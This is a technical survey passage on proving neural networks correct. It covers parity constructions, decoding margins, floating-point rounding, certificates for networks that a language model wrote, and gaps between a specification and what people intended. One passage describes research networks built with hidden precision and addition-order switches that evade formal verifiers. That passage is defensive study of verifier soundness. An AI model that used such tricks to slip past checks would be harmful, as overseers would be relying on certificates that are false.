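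Chiang and Cholak's two-layer transformer for parity still gives the right answer at every length. Let $k$ be the number of ones, and number the $n$ positions from 0, with a special marker at position 0. The first attention head weights all positions equally, which gives $k/n$ and $1/n$. At each position $i$, the feed-forward step then computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\text{ReLU}(k-i+1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(k-i) + \text{ReLU}(k-i-1)\big]$$

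This is $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else, so the network has marked the position whose number equals the count of ones. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even positions. The network subtracts what the second head reads from what the first head reads. When $n$ is even, the resulting score is

$$(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

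where $c$ is a positive constant in the weights. The score is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if $k$ is even. For odd $n$ the formula is more complicated, but the sign is still right.

At $n = 1{,}000$, the score is at most 0.000002 in absolute value. The network converts the score into a probability that the string is odd and accepts the string if that probability is above one half. For an odd string of this length, the probability is at most 0.5000005. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of 1 to 1,000 bits and found no errors.

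Such a small margin is enough for a final answer but not for an intermediate result. Yang, Chiang and colleagues explain that a component whose two possible outputs differ by only about $1/n$ cannot feed into one that requires a fixed difference, such as 0 versus 1.

Chiang and Cholak restore a fixed margin with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \epsilon}$. They apply it to a vector containing the score $s$, its negative $-s$ and zeros. If $\epsilon = 0$, the normalised score has the same size however small $s$ was. But every implementation they know of uses a positive $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the value in their training experiments, normalisation turns a score of 0.000002 into only about 0.0006, and longer strings still give smaller scores.

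*A completely uniform transformer for parity* uses sharper attention instead. Its last layer takes a weighted average of the numbers $(-1)^i$, with the most weight on the position that equals the number of ones. That position's lead shrinks as $n$ grows, so the construction multiplies the scores by a factor $f(n)$ large enough to bring the average within ⅓ of +1 or −1. The network gets $f(n)$ from its position codes, the first $n$ of which average exactly $f(n)$, so the codes must grow without limit. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) note in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that the earlier construction came with no bound on this growth. They build a four-layer softmax transformer whose codes grow only polynomially and which needs no layer normalisation.

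They also show that one layer cannot compute parity at all lengths. Flipping any of the $n$ bits in a string changes its parity. But for any function that a one-layer transformer computes, the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over random strings of length $n$, is at most about $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) allows the rest of the network to grow with the input. If a ratio of two polynomials processes the attention layer's output, computing parity requires the number of heads times the degree of that ratio to grow at least in proportion to $n$. Hsu's corresponding bound for ReLU networks depends on the margin.

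### Restoring values between steps

A margin makes a single read safe, but small errors can add up over a long computation. If every pass shifted a stored +1 by 0.0001 in the same direction, the value could fall to 0.9 after a thousand passes and to 0 after ten thousand, where it no longer encodes either bit. Networks prevent this by moving values back to the nearest valid code. For bits encoded as 0 and 1, Yang, Chiang and colleagues use two ReLU units:

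$$f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac14\big) - 2\,\text{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac34\big)$$

This returns exactly 0 for every $x$ up to ¼ and exactly 1 for every $x$ from ¾ upwards.

Loom's last layer does the same for its memory and program counter, moving any value within 0.1 of −1 or +1 back to exactly −1 or +1. If a pass starts with exact bits and shifts each by at most 0.1, it ends with exact bits. The next pass then starts without error, so error doesn't accumulate over repeated passes. This is how a network with approximate attention can satisfy the exact equation $F(E(s)) = E(\text{next}(s))$ that a proof by induction needs.

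Exact decoding requires the errors within a single pass to stay below 0.1, which Turkcan supports with tests rather than a proved bound. A version of Loom that reads only the top-scoring column, or splits its attention equally between the top two if they are nearly tied, gave results identical to the softmax version's on all 111 tests.

Brösamle and Eckstein do prove this part for their own networks. They start from hard-attention transformers in which the values passed between layers are always −1, 0 or 1. After each attention step, they add a feed-forward step that moves any number within ¼ of one of these values back to that value. They choose the softmax sharpness so that softmax and rounding together cause errors below ¼. The softmax network therefore outputs the same tokens as the hard-attention one on every input within the stated size. Several positions can tie for the top score in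 these networks, but tied positions all carry the same value, so averaging them gives that value.

This method works well because there are only three values to restore. Brösamle and Eckstein note that the restoring step would have to grow in proportion to the number of possible values. The method is therefore a poor fit for constructions that store a position as a single number between 1 and $n$ rather than as separate bits.

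### Greedy decoding and sampling

The last step is to choose the output token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the highest logit, so any positive margin gives the right token every time. Sampling gives every token in the vocabulary some chance of being chosen.

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and the right one leads each of the others by at least 20. The probability of sampling a wrong token is then at most

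$$\frac{999\,e^{-20}}{1 + 999\,e^{-20}} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

That is about two errors per million tokens, whereas greedy decoding makes none. In a constructed computer that writes its memory out as tokens, one wrong token can corrupt everything after it, because later steps read it as part of that memory. If every wrong token's logit is exactly 20 below the correct token's, only about 13% of million-token runs are free of errors.

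A larger gap makes sampling errors less likely. With a gap of 40, the probability of an error is about four in $10^{15}$ per token, though in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero. Many programs divide the logits by a number called the *temperature* before sampling. A temperature of 2 would cut the gap from 20 to 10 and raise the error rate to about 4% per token. Chiang and Cholak's parity network is an extreme case. It is always right when the program compares the probability with one half, but on strings of about a thousand bits a sampled answer would be wrong almost half the time.

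The decoding rule is therefore a premise of the theorem, and careful papers state it. Brösamle's formal model specifies greedy generation. Kozachinskiy and colleagues define the output as the token with the highest probability, with a tie producing a special symbol, so a network that scores the right and wrong answers equally does not count as correct. If a network with the same weights samples its output instead, the margin only bounds the error rate.

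## Real numbers in the proof, floating point in the machine

Most of the proofs so far assume the network computes with real numbers. Processors use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. A theorem about real numbers therefore applies to an actual machine only if someone also shows that its conclusion still holds with rounding.

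### Number formats and the order of additions

A floating-point number is a whole number, the significand, multiplied by a power of two. The significand has a fixed number of bits, which leaves gaps between neighbouring numbers, and the gaps double in width at every power of two. Most machine-learning libraries use float32 by default. Float16 and bfloat16 take half the memory and run faster on many chips. Bfloat16 has the same range as float32 but far fewer significant bits. Float16 has a few more significant bits than bfloat16, but its largest number is 65,504.

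| Format | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Stores every whole number up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 11 | 53 | $2^{53}$, about $9 \times 10^{15}$ |
| float32 | 8 | 24 | $2^{24}$ = 16,777,216 |
| float16 | 5 | 11 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | 256 |

Float32 can store $2^{24}$ and $2^{24}+2$, but not $2^{24}+1$. The usual rule rounds to the nearest available number and breaks a tie in favour of the one whose last significant bit is 0, which here is $2^{24}$. The order of additions can therefore change a sum:

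$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1$$

One unit in a neural network may add thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. Floating-point rounding can make the sum depend on that order, so two machines with identical weights and inputs can produce different outputs.

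### Where constructions lose their margin

Yang and colleagues describe a quadratic lookup that searches for address $i$ by giving each address $j$ the score $2ij - j^2$. In real numbers, the correct address always scores 1 more than its neighbours, but in float32 this is guaranteed only if no address in the memory exceeds 4,096, whose square is $2^{24}$.

In a lookup of address 4,097, the square of the address is 16,785,409. Float32 has only even numbers in that range, so the key contains 16,785,408 instead. The product $2 \times 4{,}097^2$ = 33,570,818 rounds to 33,570,816, because the gaps there are 4 wide. The score is the difference, 16,785,408. Address 4,096 needs no rounding and gets the same score, 33,562,624 − 16,777,216 = 16,785,408. Addresses 4,098 and 4,099 also get this score, so a head that averages ties returns the mean of four cells. At larger addresses, a wrong cell can score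 higher than the correct one. In a lookup of address 5,794, that address scores 33,570,436 and its neighbour 5,795 scores 33,570,440.

The outcome also depends on the order of operations. Many processors have an instruction that multiplies and adds but rounds only once. If the calculation uses this instruction and subtracts the square before adding the product, address 4,097 scores 16,785,410, 2 more than the next highest score. If it starts with the product, the tie remains. The squares stay within the safe range up to an address of about 95 million in float64, 45 in float16, and 16 in bfloat16.

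Loom's subtraction layer has a similar limit. Turkcan's proof holds for any word length, but the formula depends on the difference between $\text{ReLU}(D_i + P + 1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(D_i + P)$, where $P$ is the place value of the bit. With 25-bit words, the top bit has $P = 2^{24}$. For 0 − 0, float32 rounds the two terms to the same number, and the layer returns −3 for that bit instead of −1. With Loom's default of 8 bits, $P$ is at most 128 and this rounding error does not occur.

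The layer-norm hash fails much sooner because its margins are tiny. Brösamle and Eckstein rounded these vectors to each format and compared the dot products. In bfloat16, a lookup of position 7 gives position 6 a higher score than position 7. The same error occurs at position 8 in float16, at position 61 in float32 and at position 7,875 in float64.

Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for their own networks, which pass only −1, 0 and 1 between layers, in contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. The number of layers limits the context to far less than that. With the 96 layers of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, the construction handles 65,536 tokens. Brösamle's random-access machine avoids rounding altogether, because with 64-bit words its small whole numbers and all their partial sums fit even in bfloat16.

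Some tasks require a transformer to have a minimum precision, whatever its weights. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) considers transformers with linear attention, which omits softmax, and a single head that returns one number. Such a transformer needs at least $m$ bits of precision to decide whether two strings of $m$ bits are equal, and $m$ bits are enough. If fewer were enough, two people could compare their strings by sending a message shorter than $m$ bits, which is impossible in general.

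### Certificates for networks that a language model writes

If the weights already exist, someone can check whether rounding affects them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this for networks built by a language model, which receives a plain-language specification and a fixed architecture and writes a short Python program that sets every weight. The 15 networks in the main suite have between 127 and about 195,000 weights, and none is a transformer.

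Bhattacharjee and colleagues certify 12 of the 15 networks as exact on every input in a stated domain, including the day-of-week network after its one wrong constant was corrected. A thirteenth calculates income tax to within $1.90. The other two, a decoder for noisy messages and a motion detector, have no exact answer to match, so the researchers compare them with the best possible statistical rule.

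Some of the domains are far too large to test input by input. The checks exploit the structure of the weights instead:

| Network | Domain | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 327,680 inputs | Every input |
| Internet routing table | $2^{32}$ addresses | All $2^{20}$ patterns of the 20 bits that the weights use |
| Card-number checksum | $10^{16}$ strings of digits | 145 reachable states |
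| Sudoku validity | $9^{81}$ filled grids | Every weight, against a template with a proof |
| Gene finder | DNA of any length | 3 reachable states and 192 transitions |
| Maze distances | Grids of any size | 80 local configurations |

Testing every card number would take about 300 years at a million strings per second. But the network's hidden units only add up contributions from the digits, and many strings lead to the same sums. The check therefore adds one digit at a time and keeps each distinct combination of sums and correct remainder only once. It ends with 145 combinations and takes a tenth of a second.

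These checks all use exact whole numbers or fractions, so they still have to be connected to float32 arithmetic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use two results to make that connection.

**Theorem 1** gives a condition under which float32 does not round at all. Every float32 weight is a whole number divided by a power of two. The products and the bias that a unit adds are therefore all multiples of some small step, the grid unit. Write $\hat W_{ij}\hat x_j$ and $\hat b_i$ for the products and the bias of unit $i$, measured in grid units. The condition is

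$$M_i = \sum_j |\hat W_{ij}\hat x_j| + |\hat b_i| \le 2^{24}$$

If the condition holds for every unit and every input in the domain, and all numbers stay within float32's range, then float32 computes every partial sum exactly, whatever the order of addition.

For example, suppose a unit has weights 0.75 and −0.5, a bias of 0.25, and inputs 3 and 5. The grid unit is a quarter. The terms are 9, −10 and 1 quarters, so $M_i$ is 20. Each partial sum is a whole number of quarters between −20 and 20 whatever the order of addition, and float32 stores all of those exactly. The sum of $2^{24}$, 1 and $-2^{24}$ fails the condition, because the absolute values of its terms total $2^{25}+1$.

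With such a theorem, testing every input once in float32 proves correctness for every order of additions, not only the order used in the test. Among the certified networks with a fixed domain, the largest total is about 2.1 million, roughly an eighth of the limit.

**Lemma 1** covers networks that do round. A weight such as 0.01 has no short binary form, so its grid is extremely fine and the total in Theorem 1 becomes enormous. The lemma instead follows a bound on the error from layer to layer:

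$$\epsilon_\ell = |W_\ell|\,\epsilon_{\ell-1} + \gamma_n\big(|W_\ell|(|h_{\ell-1}| + \epsilon_{\ell-1}) + |b_\ell|\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the previous layer's output, $n$ is the number of terms in the sum, and $\gamma_n$ is about $n/2^{24}$. The first part is the error from the previous layer after it passes through the weights, and the second is the new rounding error. If the final error is smaller than the margin, the network's decision is correct regardless of the order of the additions.

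If a unit adds 33 exact terms whose absolute values total 4,000, its error is at most about $33 \times 4{,}000 / 2^{24}$, or 0.008. If the program then rounds the result to the nearest whole number, the error is well within the margin of 0.5, so the rounded answer is correct. If another layer multiplies the result by 10 before the rounding, the error can grow to about 0.08, plus that layer's own rounding error. The network that reads Roman numerals has a total error of at most 0.0088, with the same margin of 0.5.

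Large cancelling numbers weaken the tax network's guarantee in floating point. In exact arithmetic, the network's output is within about two cents of the correct tax, but in float32 the proven error bound is $1.90. Most of the increase comes from a bias of −30 that keeps part of the network switched off and a +30 that cancels it when that part is needed. The measured error was much smaller, at most 18 cents across all whole-dollar incomes, with the additions done in one particular order.

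Bhattacharjee and colleagues also generated 30 new specifications with random details: ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables, five calendars and five tax schedules. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 built a network for each, without being able to run it before submitting it. Only the first submission counted. All 25 check-digit, routing and calendar networks were certified exact. The five tax networks were within 11 cents at every whole dollar in one float32 run, but none was exact to the cent. Lemma 1 guaranteed an error below $1 for only one tax network.

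A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded on 23 of the same 30 specifications, and on 25 when it was allowed to reason longer and run its code. The tasks come from four familiar families, and the prompt included a hint about a useful technique, so these success rates may not hold for unfamiliar tasks.

### Settings that void a certificate

Theorem 1 and Lemma 1 assume standard float32 or a wider format for every multiplication and addition, with rounding to the nearest number. Several common settings break that assumption:

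- TF32, a mode of some graphics chips that shortens numbers to 11 significant bits before multiplying them.
- Automatic conversion to float16 or bfloat16.
- "Fast-math" options that rearrange calculations and lower their precision.
- Winograd and Fourier methods for convolution, which calculate different intermediate values.
- Replacing extremely small numbers with zero, which Theorem 1 also excludes.

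None of these settings changes the weights file, so a user could turn one on to save time without realising that the certificate no longer applies.

The maze network calculates each cell's distance from a goal by spreading a signal one cell per step while its running totals grow. In float32, it is exact for up to 1,398,101 steps. On a 40-cell corridor, it gives wrong distances from step 684 in float16 and from step 88 in bfloat16.

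One total in that corridor grows by 3 per step. Float16 stores every whole number up to 2,048 but only even ones just above that, so the first multiple of 3 it cannot store is 2,049. In bfloat16, the first is 261. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had predicted failures between steps 512 and 700 in float16 and between steps 64 and 90 in bfloat16, but they worked out the exact cause only after the runs. The shortest-path network starts from 4,096 and subtracts edge lengths, so it can be wrong from the first edge in both formats.

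### Verifiers that check a different network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a finished network, often robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input changes the network's answer. A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that leading verifiers are sound only for the network in real arithmetic. Many verifiers account for rounding only in their own calculations. Their bounds on the real-number output are correct, but a deployed network's rounded output can fall outside them.

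Many verifiers use some form of interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds the bounds outwards. If the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the deployed network, with the same precision and rounding, its interval contains the network's output. Szász and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails if the deployed network may use any order, because for some inputs the interval calculated in one order does not contain the result of another. Adding the largest numbers first does not solve the problem, and they suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general.

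A practical test of verifiers used a network that recognises handwritten digits, with hidden switches built into it. One switch is a neuron that computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which gives 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. Depending on the result, the network either works normally or gives wrong answers. With the same weights, it classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other.

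Other switches depend on the order of additions. On a graphics chip, one of these networks had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks, in ten configurations. All ten detected the easiest order switch but missed the precision switch and the hardest order switch. The precision switch did trigger, but the hardest order switch never triggered in any of their eight test environments, so it is only a potential danger.

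They propose verifying the deployed network itself, preferably on a system that always performs its operations in the same order, with a verifier that follows that order, precision and rounding exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors are easier to bound, but they do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. Theorem 1 instead makes the order of operations irrelevant by ruling out rounding. The neuron that computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ would fail its condition.

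### What sound verification costs

The hidden switches are deliberate sabotage, and ordinary trained networks seem much less fragile. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false guarantees from a robustness checker with a machine-checked proof that it is correct for real arithmetic. For three normally trained image networks, a search found none at the usual sizes of input change. False guarantees occurred only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

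Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network, and a bias in the output layer to cancel it. The biases cancel in real arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in float32. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the checker still declared 9,549 of 10,000 test images robust. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. In a similarly altered network for colour photographs, 370 of the guarantees issued (7.9%) were false.

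Large numbers that cancel each other also occur in constructions built in good faith, such as the quadratic lookup and the tax network. The reassuring result for trained networks is therefore a poor guide to constructed ones.

Murray's checker adds a proved bound on how much float32 outputs can differ from the real-number outputs, for every input within the permitted change. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input. With the added bound, the share of digit images certified falls only from 95.7% to 95.5%, but the share of colour photographs falls from 46.1% to 18.9%. Using measurements from a float64 run of the network raises the photograph figure to 33.0%. The colour-photograph network had by far the largest loss of the six that Murray tested. In float16 the bounds are so loose that the checker certifies nothing. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the checker is an unverified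 Python program.

A more direct approach is to verify the code that runs the network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show why this can matter even for a single function. In real arithmetic, SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x = 15.000003$.

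They collected 912 verification problems in C, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. CBMC solved the most, 371, but gave wrong verdicts on another 121. ESBMC gave no wrong verdicts but solved only 162.

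Size was the main obstacle for the verifiers. On average, they solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but only 3% of those about control networks with 64 to 256 neurons per layer. Newer versions have not steadily improved. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 problems and got ten wrong, while its 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114.

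## The specification and the inputs it covers

A network with exact arithmetic can still give wrong answers if its specification is wrong. People choose the specification $S$ and the domain $D$ of a correctness theorem before the proof begins, and the proof does not check whether either matches what they wanted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that if someone specifies an outdated tax schedule, the network still passes certification.

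### Proofs of the wrong thing

Software verification has the same problem, which *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) calls the intent-specification gap. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. The program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and the verifier accepts it.

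They also measured how often such gaps occur when a language model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. With the prompt from an earlier method, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for a standard set of coding tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, so the verifier had checked only properties such as termination. Vempaty and colleagues' own system makes every program refer to a separately written specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools are right, the specifications for those programs permitted wrong answers.

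A specification derived from the program can repeat the program's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models a requirement together with code that might be wrong. Some of the specifications the models wrote were weak or repeated the code's mistakes, so incorrect code passed verification. The same could happen with a specification derived from a network's weights. The check caught the day-of-week network's wrong constant because it used the real calendar, whereas a specification derived from the weights would have contained the same error.

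Someone has to compare the specification with an outside source. The thresholds in the tax network's specification were written from memory, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues later confirmed all 14 against the tax authority's announcement. They also point out that the network implements the 2024 rate schedule, but people with taxable incomes below $100,000 use a separate tax table. Even a perfect implementation of the schedule could therefore give those people a result that differs from the official figure.

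A word such as "optimal" can refer to more than one specification. In their notebook, the researchers called their decoder for noisy messages provably optimal. But a decoder can look for the most likely whole message or for the most likely value of each bit separately, and the two methods sometimes disagree. The network finds the most likely whole message, except in near ties. At the highest noise level tested, decoding each bit separately makes 1.8% fewer bit errors.

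### An exact executor repeats the solver's mistakes

In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, Roy and Karmakar (2026) construct a transformer that performs causal discovery, working out from data which variables directly influence which others. The result should be a graph of arrows with no cycles. The transformer imitates an existing solver that stores a matrix $W$ of arrow weights and a multiplier $\alpha$ that affects how heavily it penalises cycles. Each update adjusts $W$ to fit the data better and reduce cycles, sets small weights to zero, and then adjusts $\alpha$ if scheduled.

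The theorem covers a single solver update. In exact real arithmetic, the network returns the same new $W$ and $\alpha$ as the solver for every valid state with up to $p_{\max}$ variables. The network has $2\lceil \log_2 p_{\max} \rceil + 8$ layers, or 18 for 32 variables. Its depth grows slowly because it uses repeated squaring to compute the high matrix power needed to measure cycles. An outside program chooses the step sizes and decides when to stop.

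The theorem does not address whether the final graph is right. Roy and Karmakar replayed the network's arithmetic on 220 synthetic datasets based on seven benchmark graphs, and got exactly the solver's final weights and graphs every time. The replay and the solver recovered two of the benchmark graphs perfectly and made identical mistakes on three others. On the largest of those three, they averaged about 32 mistakes, compared with 21 for a different solver. These runs did not use the full transformer, but in separate tests on 254 single updates, it matched the solver to within tiny rounding errors.

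Roy and Karmakar also work out what else a correct graph requires. They split the total error in the weights into three parts:

$$\delta = \text{computation error} + \text{optimisation error} + \text{statistical error}$$

Suppose every true arrow has a weight of at least $\beta$ in absolute value, and the total error in each estimate is at most $\delta$. In absolute value, the estimate is at most $\delta$ for a missing arrow and at least $\beta - \delta$ for a real one. If $\delta < \beta/2$, a threshold between these two values separates missing arrows from real ones. In the experiments, $\beta$ was at least 0.5 and the threshold was 0.3, so a total error below 0.2 guarantees the right graph. Exact execution removes only the computation error. The statistical error can remain even with unlimited data, because the solver's estimates are biased toward small weights.

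A proof by induction also needs a specification that each step returns the complete encoding of the next state. An earlier implementation met only the weaker specification of returning the right $W$ and $\alpha$, and left old intermediate values in its scratch space. Tests that encoded each input afresh did not reveal the fault, but when the researchers fed the full output straight back in, $\alpha$ was off by as much as 0.101 within three updates.

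### How much a specification settles

For the sum of two integers, $S(x)$ contains exactly one answer, so a theorem can fully settle whether the network is right. The specification still has to define conventions, such as what happens when a result overflows. An 8-bit Loom returns 127 for −128 − 1, which is correct by its specification but wrong in ordinary arithmetic.

A specification with a tolerance accepts every answer close enough to the true value $t(x)$:

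$$S(x) = \{\,y : |y - t(x)| \le \tau\,\}$$

For the tax network, the proved tolerance $\tau$ is $1.90 for single filers and $1.84 for joint filers, for every income up to $2 million. That is close enough for a household budget, but not for a form that must be right to the cent. The tolerance also doesn't ensure that a higher income gets a higher tax. At a tax rate of 10%, an extra dollar of income adds only 10 cents of tax, so the network could return a lower tax for the higher income and still be within the tolerance. If another program compares the output with a cut-off and the true value is near it, even a one-cent error can reverse that program's decision.

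A partial specification only rules some answers out. If $S(x)$ is the set of all legal moves in a game, a proof shows that the network never makes an illegal move, but a network that always picks the worst legal move also meets this specification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certify a stronger property, that their tic-tac-toe network never loses. In 33 positions several moves tie for the top score, so the check follows every tied choice, and the network loses none of the resulting 1,264 games. The certificate does not require the network to win when it could. A partial specification is useful if it rules out the outcomes that matter most, but dangerous if someone mistakes it for a full one, as in the largest-number example.

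There is no agreed $S(x)$ for a helpful answer from a chatbot, and the closest thing is a written code of conduct such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that bring two values into conflict, such as a user who wants a board presentation to promise guaranteed savings with no caveats. Three language models then judged whether answers complied with the Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles.

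Some principles also contradicted each other. A majority of the judges found fault with all five models' answers to 9.7% of the requests on which OpenAI's models gave very different answers, compared with 0.7% of those on which they gave similar ones. If two binding rules require incompatible answers to an input $x$, $S(x)$ is empty, and no network can satisfy the specification on $x$.

A proof about helpfulness would therefore have to use a precise substitute. It could show that an answer never contains a string from a fixed list, or that a particular judge model would approve every answer. The second substitute would reproduce the judge's mistakes, just as the causal-discovery network reproduces the solver's. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they usually have no mathematical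 definition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that the methods available at the time could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

### Distribution shift inside and outside the domain

The domain has to include every condition the proof uses. Besides the range and format of the inputs, these may include settings such as the number of rounds a network runs. Most input formats accept inputs outside the domain. For example, the day-of-week network still returns a weekday for 30 February.

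*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs met in use and those used for training or testing. If inputs inside the domain merely become more or less frequent, a correctness theorem still holds, because it does not depend on frequencies. An error rate can change a great deal. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the network gets wrong, $P$ the old distribution and $Q$ the new one. If no input is more than $r$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then

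$$Q(A) \le r\,P(A)$$

The new error rate can reach this limit if the inputs that became more frequent are the ones in $A$.

A network's error rate depends on which inputs it receives. Suppose the routing network, which looks up where to send internet traffic, has a fault that affects only addresses starting with one 20-bit pattern. If all addresses are equally likely, the error rate is about one in a million, and a test with 20,000 random addresses has a 98% chance of missing the fault. If a popular service at those addresses attracts a tenth of all traffic, the error rate rises to 10%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found 158 single-weight changes that broke this network, and 20,000 random tests missed 29 of them.

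A theorem or an error rate applies only to inputs within its stated scope. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took the architecture of their day-of-week network and trained networks with it on dates from 1900 to 2099. The chosen setup was almost always right on held-out dates from those years. On dates in other centuries from 1600 to 2399, the networks were right only 7% to 15% of the time, about the same as the 14% expected from guessing. Networks trained on Roman numerals up to 999 got every numeral from 1,000 to 3,999 wrong.

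The constructed networks handle these inputs because their specifications included them. They too fail outside their domains. The tax network, for example, uses a bias of −30 to switch off the units for the other filing status. Income enters in units of $100,000, so an income a little above $3 million outweighs that bias. The resulting errors start at $3,029,200 for single filers and $3,014,600 for joint filers.

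### Limits and guards

None of these networks warns the user when an input is outside its domain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore list each network's limits and suggest a *guard*, a cheap check that the surrounding program can make:

| Network | Domain | Outside it | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of week | Real dates, 1600–2399 | Returns some weekday | Validate the date |
| Tax | Incomes up to $2 million | Error grows | Flag higher incomes |
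| Sudoku validity | Completely filled grids | Calls unfinished grids invalid | Count the filled cells |
| Hydrogen counter for molecules | No atom with too many bonds | Returns 0 hydrogens for such an atom | Compare the bonds with the permitted number |
| Gene finder | Letters A, C, G and T, with the first triplet starting at the first letter | Treats unknown letters as "not in a gene" | Check the alphabet |
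| Maze distances | At least as many steps as the longest distance | Returns the number of steps for farther cells | Flag outputs equal to the number of steps |

A guard only catches the violations it checks for. The gene finder, for example, reads DNA in groups of three letters. If a sequence is missing its first letter, every group shifts by one letter, but the sequence still passes the alphabet check. Someone has to establish the starting point another way.

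The routing network and the card-number checksum need almost no guard because their domains include every input the format can represent. The surrounding program only has to check that the input is properly encoded.

### Where the shortest-path network stops

The shortest-path network calculates the distance from a starting point to every node of a graph whose edges have whole-number lengths from 1 to 5. It stores a closeness $c(v)$ for each node $v$, which is $B = 4{,}096$ at the start and 0 everywhere else. In each round, every node takes the larger of its own closeness and the best value from its neighbours $u$, minus the length $w_{uv}$ of the connecting edge:

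$$c_{t+1}(v) = \max\Big(c_t(v),\ \max_u\big(c_t(u) - w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

Theorem 2 in *Spec2Weights* shows by induction that after $t$ rounds

$$c_t(v) = \max\big(0,\ B - d_t(v)\big)$$

where $d_t(v)$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to $v$ with at most $t$ edges. The formula holds at the beginning. If it holds after $t$ rounds, a neighbour at distance $d_t(u)$ contributes $B - d_t(u) - w_{uv}$, so the largest contribution comes from the shortest route. A neighbour with closeness 0 contributes a negative number, which never wins. A shortest path visits no node twice, so in a graph with $|V|$ nodes the distances are final after $|V| - 1$ rounds. The network then outputs

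$$B - c(v) = \min\big(d(v),\ 4{,}096\big)$$

The proof also requires the weights to compute the maximum of $c$ and $m$ correctly, where $m$ is the best value from the neighbours. They compute it as $\text{ReLU}(c) + \text{ReLU}(m - c)$, which equals $c + (m - c) = m$ if $m$ is larger than $c$, and $c$ otherwise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked all 16.8 million pairs of $c$ and $m$ that can occur. This check covers graphs of any size because every node follows the same rule.

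According to the paper's abstract, the network is exact if and only if the distance is at most 4,096, but a table gives the limit as "$d < 4096$". The formula shows that the abstract is correct. At a distance of 4,096, the closeness is 0 and the network correctly outputs 4,096. At 4,097 it still outputs 4,096, which is wrong. The researchers measured the first error at 4,097 on a path whose edges all have length 1, as the theorem predicts.

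If every edge has length 5, node $k$ along the path is at distance $5k$. Node 819 is at distance 4,095, so its output is correct. Node 820 is at distance 4,100, but its output is 4,096. The researchers' run confirmed that node 820 is the first with a wrong output.

Earlier tests on graphs of up to 200 nodes found no errors, but they could not have reached the limit because the longest possible distance in such a graph is 199 × 5 = 995.

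The suggested guard flags any output of 4,096, including those for nodes whose distance is exactly 4,096 and nodes that no path reaches. A correctly run network never returns a wrong value below 4,096. However, the guard does not detect when the network has run for too few rounds. For example, if a node is 5 away by a direct edge and 2 away by a route of two edges, the network returns 5 after one round, and the guard does not flag the error.

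The limit comes from the constant $B$ in the weights. For this network, float32 is exact as long as $2B + 5 \le 2^{24}$, so a designer could raise $B$ to about 8.4 million.

### Input length and position codes

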